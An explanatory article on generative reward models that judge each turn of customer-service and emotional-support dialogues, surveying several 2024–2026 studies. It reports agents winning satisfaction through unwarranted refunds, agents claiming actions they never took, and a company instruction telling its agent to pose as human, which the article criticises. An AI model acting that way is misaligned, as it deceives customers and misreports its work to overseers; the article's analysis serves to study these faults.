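# Generative reward models that judge each turn of a dialogue for empathy, procedure and logic

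## Why a score at the end of a conversation is not enough

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of another model's output and ends with a score for use in training. Developers of customer-service agents, emotional-support chatbots and clinical interviewers have begun to use such models to score every reply in a conversation, so that training rewards the course of the conversation as well as its result. The models typically assess whether a reply takes account of what the person feels (empathy), comes at the right point in a prescribed order of steps (procedure), and follows from what the person has already said (logic).

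The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes an attempt, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In the simplest version for dialogue, the model receives one score at the end of the conversation. Scoring every reply takes much more computation, because a second model has to read and assess each one. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the single score leaves something out.

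### A conversation as a series of decisions

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It reads its instructions and the person's opening message, writes a reply, receives an answer, and replies again with the longer conversation as context. A *turn* here means one reply by the policy together with the conversation before it, because the same reply can be right at one point in a conversation and wrong at another. For example, "I have refunded your order" is fine only after the policy has looked up the order.

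*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the conversation as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of sequential choice. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the reply plus any decision that goes with it, such as paying compensation. The person's next message creates the next state.

Training takes thousands of conversations, far more than anyone could ask real customers or patients to sit through. They are replaced by a *user simulator*, a second language model that plays the customer, patient or help-seeker using a persona and some private facts. The simulator can also supply the score by rating its own satisfaction when the conversation ends. That rating is an *outcome reward*, one score for the whole conversation. A *process reward* scores a single turn, or a single step in a chain of reasoning. An outcome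 reward raises the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which turns were responsible for the result.

### Four versions of one complaint

Much of the work on dialogue uses an algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. Any such algorithm needs a baseline, since a score of 6 is good news or bad news depending on what one expected. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the score. GRPO does without that network. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

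advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes all the text that the policy wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the more the likelihood changes, within limits that keep each update small and the policy close to the model it started from.

Suppose a customer of a food-delivery company complains that her dinner was ruined. The company's standard operating procedure (SOP) is to ask what went wrong, look up the order, then offer compensation in proportion to the loss. The policy model handles the same opening message four times, and the simulated customer rates her satisfaction out of ten after each conversation.

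| Conversation | What the policy did | Score | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refunded the whole £24, then asked what was wrong | 9 | +1.4 |
| B | Asked, looked up the order, refunded a missing £3 drink | 6 | +0.2 |
| C | Did the same as in B, then signed off curtly | 5 | −0.2 |
| D | Asked for the order number twice and settled nothing | 2 | −1.4 |

The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation 2.5, so conversation A has an advantage of (9 − 5.5) ÷ 2.5 = 1.4.

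In conversation A, the policy apologised and refunded £24 in its first turn. It then asked what had happened, and the customer mentioned a missing drink. In its last two turns, it logged the restaurant's mistake and wished her a pleasant evening. She left satisfied, as most people would after receiving £24 for a £3 drink. All four turns receive the same +1.4, so the next update reinforces the unexamined refund as strongly as the polite goodbye. In conversation C, the first turns followed the SOP exactly but receive a penalty of 0.2 because of a curt sentence that came later. The same opening question earns a small reward in conversation B.

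A single score at the end gives less precise feedback as conversations get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a case where one wrong tool call at the third turn receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

Averaging over many groups can address the problem in conversation C. The opening question will turn up in good conversations and bad ones, and if it helps more often than it hurts, the pushes add up in its favour. This is why outcome-only training works at all, but the pushes are noisy, so it needs a large number of sampled conversations. Averaging does not fix conversation A. If customers like money they had no claim to, the premature refund raises satisfaction every time, and more samples only reinforce it. Dividing the same score among the turns more cleverly would not help either, because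 the fault lies in what the score measures. Gao and colleagues call resolutions achieved through unnecessary compensation "false successes".

### How often the two faults turn up

The clearest demonstration of the noise is a small guessing game in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026). A shopping assistant learns to work out which object a customer means when several fit the description. It may ask up to three questions, each of which lowers its reward by 0.1, and then names an object, for +1 if right and −1 if wrong. GRPO, with four sampled dialogues per group, gives identical credit to a useful question and a redundant one in the same dialogue. And when all four dialogues earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

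Their GRPO runs began from a model that had learned by imitation when to ask questions and already earned an average reward of 0.938. GRPO did not improve on it. In one of five runs, the policy stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training dialogues, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that called for two or more. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one run, and the starting model had little room to improve. ArCHer, a rival algorithm that does estimate the value of each utterance, also finished below the starting point, so the lack of per-turn credit cannot be the whole explanation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) reports a similar collapse to one question in simulated diagnosis after training on outcomes alone.

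*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare, and checks the final result and the procedure separately. In one task, a customer disputes a card transaction. Two models can file the same dispute and leave identical records, even though only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, as US payment rules require in that situation. Across seven models and 840 runs, 69.3% of runs reached the right result, but about four in five of those broke at least one procedural requirement. Only 13.8% of all runs reached the right result without breaking any.

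The "at least one" figure counts small omissions together with serious ones, because any single failed item fails the whole run in this benchmark. Even so, an earlier study with different rules supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successes on tau-bench, a widely used test in which models handle airline and retail requests. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes concealed a violation, such as misstating the rules or claiming to have done something that the model had not done. Their judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested, which is not ideal. However, they also checked 131 cases by hand and found faults in both the benchmark and the models, including accidental successes caused by the user simulator.

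Neither study trained a model. They measured the quality of the reward signal that outcome-only training would use. On Yu and colleagues' tasks, most of the rewards would have gone to conversations with something wrong in them.

### From a number to a written judgement

The obvious remedy is to score each turn as well. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO that does this for mathematics. A reward model scores every step of a solution, and each step's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that step onwards. Dialogue turns are harder to score than mathematical steps, which are either right or wrong. Whether a reply to an angry customer was warm enough, or came too early, is a matter of judgement, and that judgement is hard to automate.

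Dialogue researchers first scored parts of a conversation with small, specially trained models. *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan, 2023) trained a model to output one number for how well a stretch of conversation carries out a prescribed step, such as verifying the customer's identity. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained three classifiers that grade emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration as absent, weak or strong, and rewarded replies whose grades matched those of a reference reply.

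The standard reward model for general-purpose chatbots also outputs a bare number. Its makers take a language model and add a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a reply into a single value, r. They then show it pairs of replies that people have ranked, and adjust it to fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two values into a probability:

P(people prefer reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

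A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The network's weights encode whatever the raters cared about, so a developer can't look up why a reply scored 1.3, and can't change the criteria without collecting new rankings.

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It takes the criteria as text along with the conversation, writes an assessment, and gives a mark. For the first turn of conversation A, a scalar model might return 0.8, perhaps because apologies and refunds tend to please raters. A generative judge given the SOP could write that the apology was warm but that the policy issued a refund before establishing what was wrong, and give full marks for empathy and none for procedure. If the company changes its refund rules, it can edit the written criteria to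 match.

### The first generative reward models, 2024–2025

Prompting a capable language model to grade answers, a practice called *LLM-as-a-judge*, is older than the generative reward model. In 2024, researchers began to train models specifically to write judgements. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes one such model for mathematics. The verifier writes a step-by-step check of a solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks because any one check may contain a mistake.

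One of their examples shows how written reasoning can help a verifier catch an error. A man cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month and subscribes to one streaming service for 10 dollars, plus two more that normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% off as a bundle. The solution under review contains an error: it applies the discount to 10 dollars in total rather than 10 dollars each, which makes the bundle 8 dollars instead of 16 and the man's savings 42 dollars. A model that outputs only a score gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier worked out the price of the bundle, found the discrepancy, and gave the solution 0.0015. This example is hand-picked, but over the whole test set of school mathematics problems, using the verifier to choose among several candidate solutions raised the share of correct answers from 73% to 93.4%.

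A few months later, *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from mathematics to general conversation, where there is no correct answer. Its model reads two replies, reasons in writing about both, and names the better one. Reasoning helped even before any training. An off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters agreed with the recorded preferences 52% of the time when it answered directly, which is close to chance, and 68% when it wrote out its reasons and took a majority vote. Training brought it to about 74%, level with a Bradley–Terry model on the same kind of data, and it did clearly better than that model on unfamiliar data.

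Fine-tuning the model only on reasoning that had led to the right verdict left its accuracy at 67%. Accuracy improved when the training contrasted good reasoning with reasoning that had led to the wrong verdict. In one sample, a user asks for the names of two sea animals, and one reply gives two while the other gives three. The untrained judge called the longer list more comprehensive and potentially more helpful. The trained judge chose the shorter reply on the grounds that the user had asked for two.

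The version that the dialogue studies drew on came from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University in April 2025. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, wanted one judge for any kind of request, so they could not use a fixed list of criteria. Their model first writes its own principles for the request, then critiques each reply against them, and finally gives each reply a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A preliminary experiment had suggested that principles can improve accuracy. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, a 27-billion-parameter model was right 59% of the time without principles, 64% with principles it wrote itself, and 68% with a selection of principles that had previously led to correct verdicts. The last figure overstates the benefit, because the selection used the right answers. For GPT-4o, a stronger model,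 writing its own principles made no difference.

Training then had two stages. First, the researchers collected judgements from existing models, removed those that disagreed with the known preference, dropped the questions on which every attempt was right, and fine-tuned the judge on the rest. They then applied GRPO, this time to the judge, with a reward of +1 when its scores ranked the best reply first and −1 otherwise. In use, the judge can score the same replies many times, with new principles each time, and add up the scores. Over eight rounds, a scale of 1 to 10 becomes a scale of 8 to 80, so two replies that tie at 7 in one round may well have different totals. Repetition does not help a scalar model, because it returns the same number every time. Gao and colleagues cite this work as the inspiration for their own turn-by-turn judge.

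Later generative judges mostly extend the written reasoning before the verdict. *ConsistRM* (2026) reports that they have still tended to depend on labelled data and multi-stage training, so the human rankings are still in use.

### Scoring one reply or comparing two

Mahan and colleagues' judge is *pairwise*, meaning that it picks the better of two replies, while DeepSeek's is *pointwise* and scores each reply separately. Comparing replies is often easier than scoring them, for people as well as for models, and nearly all public preference data consist of pairs. But GRPO needs a score for each attempt. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *CE-RM* that getting these scores from a pairwise judge often requires comparing every attempt in the group with every other and converting the wins into ratings, as in chess. Four attempts require 6 comparisons, and the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*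 would require 2,016. Hu and colleagues suspect that the prevalence of pairwise judging is one reason judges with excellent benchmark scores have disappointed in training.

Pairwise comparison also requires two replies to the same message. By the second turn of the complaint, the customer in conversation A has £24 in her account, while the customer in conversation B has just explained that her drink was missing, so the two second turns answer different messages. A trainer could restore the comparison by sampling several replies at every turn and continuing the conversation from each, but *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, notes that the number of conversations then grows exponentially with their length. With four alternatives at each of five turns, a single complaint has 1,024 endings.

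Pointwise scoring avoids all this, and most turn-by-turn judging of dialogue would be impractical without it. But a 7 in one conversation has to mean much the same as a 7 in another, and a judge that writes new criteria for every reply may apply a different standard each time. Hu and colleagues therefore have their judge write one list of criteria from the request alone and score every reply against it. On a benchmark with six candidate replies per request, an untrained judge was 83.0% accurate with this method, compared with 81.5% when it wrote new criteria for each reply and 79.8% when it wrote none.

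## Writing the criteria the judge applies to each turn

Hu and colleagues had their judge write a new list of criteria for each request. A company that receives the same few complaints every day can write the list itself and give it to the judge at every turn. Gao and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan did this for complaints about cold or unappetising food, and published the judge's instructions. Their judge is an off-the-shelf language model used without further training, so those instructions are its only source of information about what Meituan considers good service.

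### Four principles for a complaint about cold food

The judge grades every reply on four principles and gives 0%, 50% or 100% on each.

| Principle | What earns 100% | What earns 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the customer's persona | With a hostile customer: calming things down fast, refusing unreasonable demands, and settling only once it is clear that the customer is not at fault. With a friendly one: matching the warm tone, saying thank you, and volunteering compensation once the same is clear | With a hostile customer: needless questions, or compensation while fault is uncertain. With a friendly one: a cold, transactional reply |
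| Fit to the stage of the dialogue | Targeted questions while facts are missing; a gentle challenge to an unreasonable request; a concrete solution once the facts are in | A skipping, stalling or ignoring error |
| General quality | One or two factual sentences in fresh wording | Three or more sentences, an invented process, an impossible promise, or the same stock phrase again |
| Business rules of the scenario | Decisions that rest on the evidence, with compensation only where it is warranted | A voucher before the facts are known, an admission of fault without conclusive evidence, or a second voucher |

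On general quality and business rules, any one of the listed faults brings the mark down to 0%.

The stage principle scores procedure most directly. A *skipping error* is a solution offered before the dialogue has established what went wrong, like the £24 refund in conversation A. A *stalling error* is a reply that keeps apologising, sympathising or asking questions after the customer has given enough information. An *ignoring error* is a reply that accepts as valid a clearly unreasonable demand, such as a claim for the whole meal when only a drink was missing.

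The judge has to penalise both skipping and stalling. If only early offers lost marks, the safest strategy would be to keep asking questions. Penalising only delay would teach the policy to make an offer immediately. The stalling rule also limits how much credit a reply can earn for sympathy. In a scored conversation that Gao and colleagues publish, a reply that contains only sympathy gets no marks for stage.

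Offering a hostile customer a voucher too early breaks three of the four principles, because it compensates while fault is uncertain, skips a stage and violates a business rule. The reward for the turn is a weighted sum of the four marks. The published settings use weights of 0.25, but list only three numbers for the four principles. If all four count equally, the early voucher loses three quarters of the reward, and a reply that runs one sentence too long loses one quarter. This ratio comes from writing much the same prohibition into three principles, and Meituan may or may not have intended it.

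The criteria must also agree with the policy's instructions. Meituan tells the policy to reply in one to three sentences but tells the judge that three sentences is too long, so a policy that follows its instructions can score 0% for general quality.

### Why there are only three marks

Gao and colleagues allow the judge only three possible marks to make its marking more reliable. A judge with a hundred to choose from could easily give the same reply 65 on one reading and 75 on the next, and the policy would then learn from a meaningless difference. With three marks, this is less likely. The total reward is also finer-grained than any single mark, since four equally weighted marks can add up to nine different values.

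The middle mark is the weak point because the judge's instructions describe a 0% reply and a 100% reply for each principle, but not a 50% reply. The paper defines 50% only as "partial adherence". That makes some sense for the stage principle, where the judge in the scored conversation gives 50% for what it calls a mild mismatch. A 50% mark is harder to interpret for the business rules, where a single fault earns 0%. Gao and colleagues did not compare their scale with a finer one, so the gain in reliability is plausible but untested.

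### Marking with information the policy lacks

Under the persona principle, the judge grades each reply against the best strategy for the customer's persona, although the policy is not given that persona. Meituan used a language model to extract 43 customer profiles from anonymised service logs. Each profile describes how the customer communicates, how readily they volunteer information, how they approach a dispute and how stable their mood is, and includes a cooperativeness score from 1 to 5. Meituan pairs each profile with a demand, such as a full refund and nothing else. The user simulator receives both the profile and the demand and acts them out. The policy receives neither, because a real agent would not know them.

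This can be unfair at the start of a conversation. Two customers, one with a hostile profile and the other with a friendly one, may open with the same sentence about a cold pudding. The same reply could then earn different persona marks, even though nothing in the policy's input distinguishes the two customers. Over thousands of conversations, these differences average out, and the policy learns to prefer whatever opening suits the mix of customers. The hidden information is more useful later in a conversation, when the customer's tone reveals the persona and the marks can train the policy to detect it.

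Real customers don't come with a persona, so a company that wanted to apply this principle to live conversations would first have to estimate one. Meituan could use the method it used on the logs, but the mark would then depend on two uncertain judgements, the persona estimate and the assessment of the turn. The simulator also fixes the persona before the first message, whereas a customer in a log may seem uncooperative because the agent handled her badly. If her persona were estimated from the whole conversation, the agent would be excused for a mood it had caused.

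### Making empathy scoreable

Gao and colleagues list empathy among the requirements they translated into principles, but the word appears only twice in the judge's instructions, once in the description of a good reply to a highly cooperative customer and once among the loops in which a reply can get stuck. The instructions don't explain what empathy is, so the judge has to rely on its own interpretation. That may be enough for a minor complaint, such as a cold pudding, but a judge of emotional-support conversations needs more guidance.

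Researchers have not settled on a definition of empathy. In *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues examined how well models adapted to empathy tasks transfer to tasks with a different theoretical basis. They found that the number of dimensions in the definition, and how well those dimensions matched what the data could show, significantly affected performance. The choice of definition therefore affects what a model learns.

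The definition that several of the 2026 training studies use comes from Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, a benchmark that tests how well a model supports a simulated person over a whole conversation. It divides what the person needs into cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. The division follows a distinction in psychology between understanding someone's state of mind, sharing their feelings, and being moved to help. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the same three dimensions and define them more closely:

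- Cognitive empathy is an accurate understanding of how the person sees the situation. It has to go beyond restating what they said, for instance by clarifying or reframing it.
- Affective empathy recognises and accepts what the person feels, without exaggerated or formulaic displays.
- Proactive empathy strengthens the person's ability to act. Advice or generic encouragement alone does not count.

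In one of their example conversations, a parent takes a son's withdrawal as proof of personal failure. A reply could question whether the withdrawal means that (cognitive), acknowledge how much it hurts (affective), or help the parent find a next step that leaves the son some room (proactive). A reply that only says how heartbreaking this sounds would score well on a single scale of emotional warmth but poorly on the cognitive and proactive dimensions.

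The main reason Zhang, Zhan and colleagues give for splitting the empathy score is that a single number tends to rise with stronger emotional expression, whether or not it helps, and models learn to produce long, templated sympathy. They also want the judge to check each criterion separately and cite evidence from the conversation, with a fixed rule then turning the checks into a score. A judge that goes straight to an overall verdict is more likely to reward fluent writing.

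*MICA* turns the three dimensions into a reward. Its training environment, adapted from *EMPA*, represents the person's unmet needs as a point with three coordinates, which is at the origin when all needs are met. After each reply, the judge moves the point, and the reward is how much closer this brings it to the origin. Suppose a person starts with a cognitive need of 3, an affective need of 4 and no proactive need, so the distance to the origin is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A reply that reduces the affective need by 1 leaves a distance of 4.24 and gets a reward of 0.76. A reply that reduces the cognitive need by 1 leaves a distance of 4.47 and gets only 0.53. The same reduction therefore gets a larger reward when it is made to the larger need, and this advantage shrinks as that need does.

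### New criteria at every turn

Huang and colleagues think that priorities should change more freely than this. Someone in distress may want reassurance first, then help in understanding what happened, and only later a plan. A judge that uses the same criteria throughout can end up rewarding advice when the person is still crying. Their method, CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), writes a new rubric before every reply. One model, the *rubric generator*, reads the conversation so far and writes criteria for each of the three dimensions, together with weights that add up to 1. A second model then marks the reply on each criterion. The reward is

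reward = w₁ × (average cognitive mark) + w₂ × (average affective mark) + w₃ × (average proactive mark)

In another example, a person is fed up with a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond. The generator gives proactive empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive 0.30 and affective 0.25, with two criteria for each. The reply under review scores 4 and 3 out of 5 on the cognitive criteria, 3 and 2 on the affective ones, and 4 and 3 on the proactive ones. Dividing the scores by 5 and averaging each pair gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, so the reward is 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.65.

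Changing the weights affects that number less than one might expect. For the parent who blamed himself or herself, the generator gave affective empathy the highest weight, 0.45, and proactive empathy the lowest, 0.25. Under those weights, the reply about the pipe would earn 0.61 instead of 0.65. But GRPO compares replies within a group, so the weights matter if they change how the replies rank. A hypothetical warmer, less practical reply with averages of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 would lose to the reply about the pipe under the pipe weights, by 0.62 to 0.65, but beat it under the parent's weights, by 0.72 to 0.61. All the replies in a group answer the same conversation and share one rubric, so the comparison stays fair even though the rubric changes from turn to turn.

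The rubrics in the training set average nearly eight criteria and 970 words, while the replies that human annotators later compared average about 75 words. Each criterion describes all six marks from 0 to 5, whereas Meituan's scale leaves the middle undefined. One rubric concerns a person who finds it strange to contact an old friend out of the blue. A reply earns 0 for "Validate the Feeling of Awkwardness" if it ridicules the feeling, 2 if it acknowledges it in passing, and 3 if it explicitly calls the hesitation understandable. The top of the scale is vaguer. The difference between a 4 and a 5 often depends on wording such as "brilliantly nuanced" and "masterful", which the marking model has to interpret.

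### How the rubric generator learns

Huang and colleagues trained the generator, a model with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. They began with about 1,500 worked examples from two existing collections of emotional-support conversations, in which each supporter's reply is labelled with the strategies it uses, such as questioning, reassurance or advice. A fixed table assigns every strategy to one of the three dimensions. A larger model received the conversation, the supporter's reply and these labels, and wrote a rubric for that turn without revealing the reply. Two other models then checked that the criteria were clear, specific to the turn and not repetitive, and used them to mark the original reply. Huang and colleagues kept a rubric only if it passed every check and the two models' overall marks were within 0.2 points of each other. This selects rubrics that different models apply consistently,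 but two models can also agree on a poor criterion.

The table of strategies is cruder than the definitions. Paraphrasing counts as cognitive empathy, although the definition requires more than restatement, and advice counts as proactive empathy, although the definition excludes advice alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are coarse, but the labels still influence which dimension the generator learns to put first.

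The other stage uses human preferences. Huang and colleagues took conversations between people and chatbots, stopped them partway, and had three strong models write the next reply. Annotators compared the replies in pairs, three people to a pair, which produced about 2,800 pairs with a majority choice. The generator then trained with GRPO. It writes a rubric from the conversation alone, the marking model applies it to both replies, and the generator earns more the further the rubric places the preferred reply ahead:

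preference reward = weighted average over criteria of tanh((mark of preferred reply − mark of other reply) ÷ 0.7)

The tanh function flattens large differences. If its inputs are marks on the 0-to-5 scale, a one-point lead on a criterion becomes 0.89 and a two-point lead becomes 0.99. A rubric therefore gains more from a small lead on many criteria than from a large lead on one.

A rubric could earn this reward with strange weights as long as the preferred reply won, so Huang and colleagues added another reward for ranking the dimensions correctly. They count the preferred reply's strategies in each dimension and apply two rules. The dimension with the most strategies should have the highest weight, and a dimension with none should not outweigh a dimension that has some. The ranking reward starts at 1 and drops by 0.5 for each violation.

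In one pair, a person who wants to be kinder to themselves mentions buying a game cartridge online. The preferred reply agrees that shopping online saves energy and asks whether they have a particular game in mind. Its labels are "questioning" and "information", which give one point to cognitive empathy, one to proactive empathy and none to affective empathy. A rubric that put affective empathy first would break both rules and earn 0. A question about a game seems a weak example of cognitive empathy. The method also assumes that the number of strategies shows what mattered, but annotators may have liked a reply because of a single sentence of comfort.

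Huang and colleagues limit the damage by giving the ranking reward a coefficient of only 0.1, and the reward's measured benefit is small. On 166 held-out pairs, rubrics from the full generator ranked the preferred reply higher 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% without the ranking reward, a difference of five pairs.

Preference training changed the generator's priorities. After training on worked examples alone, it gave the most weight to cognitive empathy at almost every turn. After the preference stage, affective empathy led in the early turns and cognitive empathy overtook it at around turn 8, while negative emotions shifted the weight towards affective empathy. This supports the idea that people want comfort before analysis. It gives less support to the idea that the conversation then moves on to action, because proactive empathy remained a minor component on average. The policies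 also trained on eight-turn conversations, so if turns are counted the same way, they had little training beyond the point where cognitive empathy takes the lead.

### Drafting a rubric from company policy

A customer-service judge can also use criteria written for each situation, but these need a firmer basis than a model's sense of what the customer needs. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance produces such criteria for its service model OlaMind. A language model receives the service policy for the situation and several reference replies from different models, then writes a list of items, each with a title, a description and a weight. Desirable behaviour carries a weight from 1 to 5, and faults carry −1 or −2. The judge checks a new reply against every item and combines the results into one reward.

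The reference replies show what can go wrong in practice, including problems that a rubric writer working only from the service policy might not have thought of. In one example, a user asks how many accounts one identity card can verify. One reference reply answers the question, then adds a plea for a good rating, with declarations of love. The resulting rubric includes an item against irrelevant information and lists rating requests as an example.

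Another user asks for help lifting an account ban. At this step, the service policy is for the agent to have the user pick a penalty record from a menu before explaining the details. The rubric gives 5 points for keeping to that task and takes off 2 for explaining the penalty too soon or for using uncertain words such as "maybe". It also gives 3 points for moderate empathy and another 3 for suitable emojis. The emoji reward is therefore larger than the 2-point penalty, though an agent that incurs the penalty would probably lose the 5 points as well.

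Some of the items are badly worded. In the rubric for the identity-card question, the item "Format Compliance" describes correct formatting but has a weight of −2. The judge has to infer that it should subtract the 2 points when the formatting is wrong. If it subtracted them whenever the description fitted the reply, it would penalise every correctly formatted reply. Someone maintaining one rubric for all conversations would have a fair chance of catching this error, but such errors are harder to catch when each request has its own rubric and they are scattered across thousands of lists.

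The rubrics seem to help modestly overall. When Gao, Shen and colleagues removed the rubric reward and kept the general rewards for dialogue quality, policy compliance and correct tool use, OlaMind's overall score on their own benchmark fell from 83.6 to 81.9. The general rewards already measured much of what the rubrics measure.

### Writing the procedure as a graph

When the order of steps matters most, a company can write down the procedure. Meituan does this in a separate rubric for evaluating finished conversations. The agent should confirm why the customer is writing, collect information, establish who is responsible, and then carry out a decision. It may soothe or negotiate at any point, but it loses the mark if it skips a step.

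A fixed sequence like this is easy to check but too strict for some conversations. Suppose the agent has established that the restaurant forgot a drink, and the customer then mentions that the soup had leaked as well. The agent should go back and collect information about the soup. A graph can allow this by making each step a node, with arrows to every step that may come next. The company can then add an arrow from "establish responsibility" back to "collect information". The judge recognises which step a reply carries out, and a simple program looks up whether an arrow leads to that step from the previous one.

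The graph makes skipping errors easy to detect, because no arrow runs from the opening message to a voucher. Stalling is harder to detect, because an agent often needs to ask more than one question. "Collect information" therefore needs an arrow back to itself, and an agent that asks for the order number five times never leaves the permitted path. The company would have to add a limit on repetitions, or leave stalling to a written criterion like Meituan's. A graph also can't check tone, or whether the agent has reached the right conclusion about who was at fault. Its advantage over a generated rubric is that someone in the company can read the whole procedure and see what it allows.

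### Whose interests the criteria serve

Written criteria show whose interests a judge's scores favor. Meituan's business rules give 0% for three faults, all of which are too generous to the customer: offering a voucher too soon, admitting fault without proof, and offering a second voucher. No matching rule penalizes refusing a voucher to a customer who deserves one. The other principles only partly cover that case. An agent that keeps a customer waiting for a solution commits a stalling error, and one that offers nothing to a highly cooperative customer after the facts are clear misses a chance to "build loyalty". A customer who is owed compensation but is rude about it has less protection. The reward also has a separate part for the simulated customer's satisfaction, which counters this bias, so the policy is not trained only on the company's interests.

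ByteDance's criteria have a similar slant. Gao, Shen and colleagues classify admitting that the platform is liable as a critical business risk because it can escalate disputes. They mean to catch inappropriate admissions, but their definition doesn't include a test of whether the platform was at fault.

Emotional support also raises the question of whose view the criteria should reflect. The annotators who chose between replies for CARE were not the people in the conversations, so the generator learned what observers think a distressed person should hear, which may differ from what the person wanted. Huang and colleagues also warn that an adaptive reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive. They recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance, neither of which is measured by the three dimensions.

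The clearest conflict of interest is over whether customers know they are talking to an AI. Meituan instructs the policy, "Never reveal I am an AI. Act purely as a human staff member," and in the same list of constraints forbids it to fabricate facts. The judge that scores turns during training has no criterion on the subject, so training does not directly reward concealment, but Meituan's evaluation rubric does. Four of its 28 points for communication go to "identity neutrality", and a reply that mentions being an AI assistant gets 0 out of 2 on the first half of that criterion. The stated purpose is to avoid making customers doubt who is serving them. An agent that truthfully answers "Am I talking to a person?" therefore scores lower on communication quality than one that dodges the question, and Gao and colleagues include this score in their evidence of better dialogue.

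ByteDance's position is less clear. Gao, Shen and colleagues count a model's claiming an incorrect identity as a risk. They also report, as an improvement in user experience, that OlaMind's pass rate in a "Turing test" of human likeness rose from 47.5% to 60.5% between its first and last stages of training. The two aims are compatible, because an agent can sound natural and still carry a label that identifies it as software. But a developer who rewards human likeness needs a separate criterion for honesty about identity, because the human-likeness score doesn't measure it.

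Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A notice at the top of the chat window might satisfy that duty whatever the agent writes underneath, but an agent told to pass as a member of staff would still undermine the notice whenever a customer asked whether it was human. To prevent this, the rubric should give no marks for avoiding the subject and score any reply that claims to come from a human being at 0%. The policy's instructions would have to change at the same time, or the judge would penalise the policy for following them.

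## Choosing or training the judge

To apply the criteria, a developer can prompt an existing model, as Meituan did, or train a model to reproduce labels that people have given to dialogue turns. Prompting is cheaper and keeps the criteria easy to change. A trained judge depends on its labels, but developers can also use those labels to measure how often any judge, including a prompted one, is wrong.

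### Prompting an existing model

Gao and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge. It is an openly downloadable, general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, larger than the policies it judges, which have 7 or 14 billion. It also plays the customer under separate instructions, so the same model produces both the marks for each turn and the satisfaction score at the end. If it overrates fluent apologies, both scores will tend to rise, and neither can be used to detect the error. The main experiments remove the judge and measure how the policy changes, which doesn't show how many of the judge's marks were wrong.

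A larger judge may mark better, but it slows training. *MICA* used Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters. Judging all the replies in a single training step took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors for the smaller policies and about 50 minutes for the larger ones, whose conversations could run to 30 turns. The judge sometimes returned marks that the training program could not read, so the researchers tightened the required format and had the judge try again.

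### Collecting labels for an empathy judge

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, trained a judge for emotional support. Their policy writes three steps of reasoning before each reply:

- History: what the person's problem is, and whether the conversation is at the stage of exploration, reassurance or action.
- Emotion: how the person feels now, based on the text and, in about a third of cases, a photograph of the person's face.
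- Strategy: which of eight techniques to use, such as restating the problem, offering comfort or making a suggestion.

The researchers drew their examples of good and bad reasoning from public emotional-support conversations in English and Chinese. They had a language model remove the incoherent or artificial ones, which made up more than 23% of the data. They then sampled mostly from the middle of each conversation, where there are fewer greetings and goodbyes, and GPT-4o wrote the three steps and a new reply.

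Twenty trained annotators marked each step "True" or "False" and compared GPT-4o's reply with the original one. They could prefer either reply, call both about equally good, or reject both. Two people labelled each example, and a third settled disagreements. The dataset has 5,467 dialogues with four labels each, or 21,868 annotations. Wang and colleagues used 4,904 dialogues for training and 563 for testing.

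In one example, a person who is lonely over the holidays has just thanked the supporter for suggesting online games and is about to look for some. The analysis still describes the person as lonely and frustrated, calls for further exploration of the problem, and recommends more reassurance. The annotators marked all three steps "False". They preferred a reply that wished the person a pleasant day over one that asked about the main challenges of staying in touch with friends and family.

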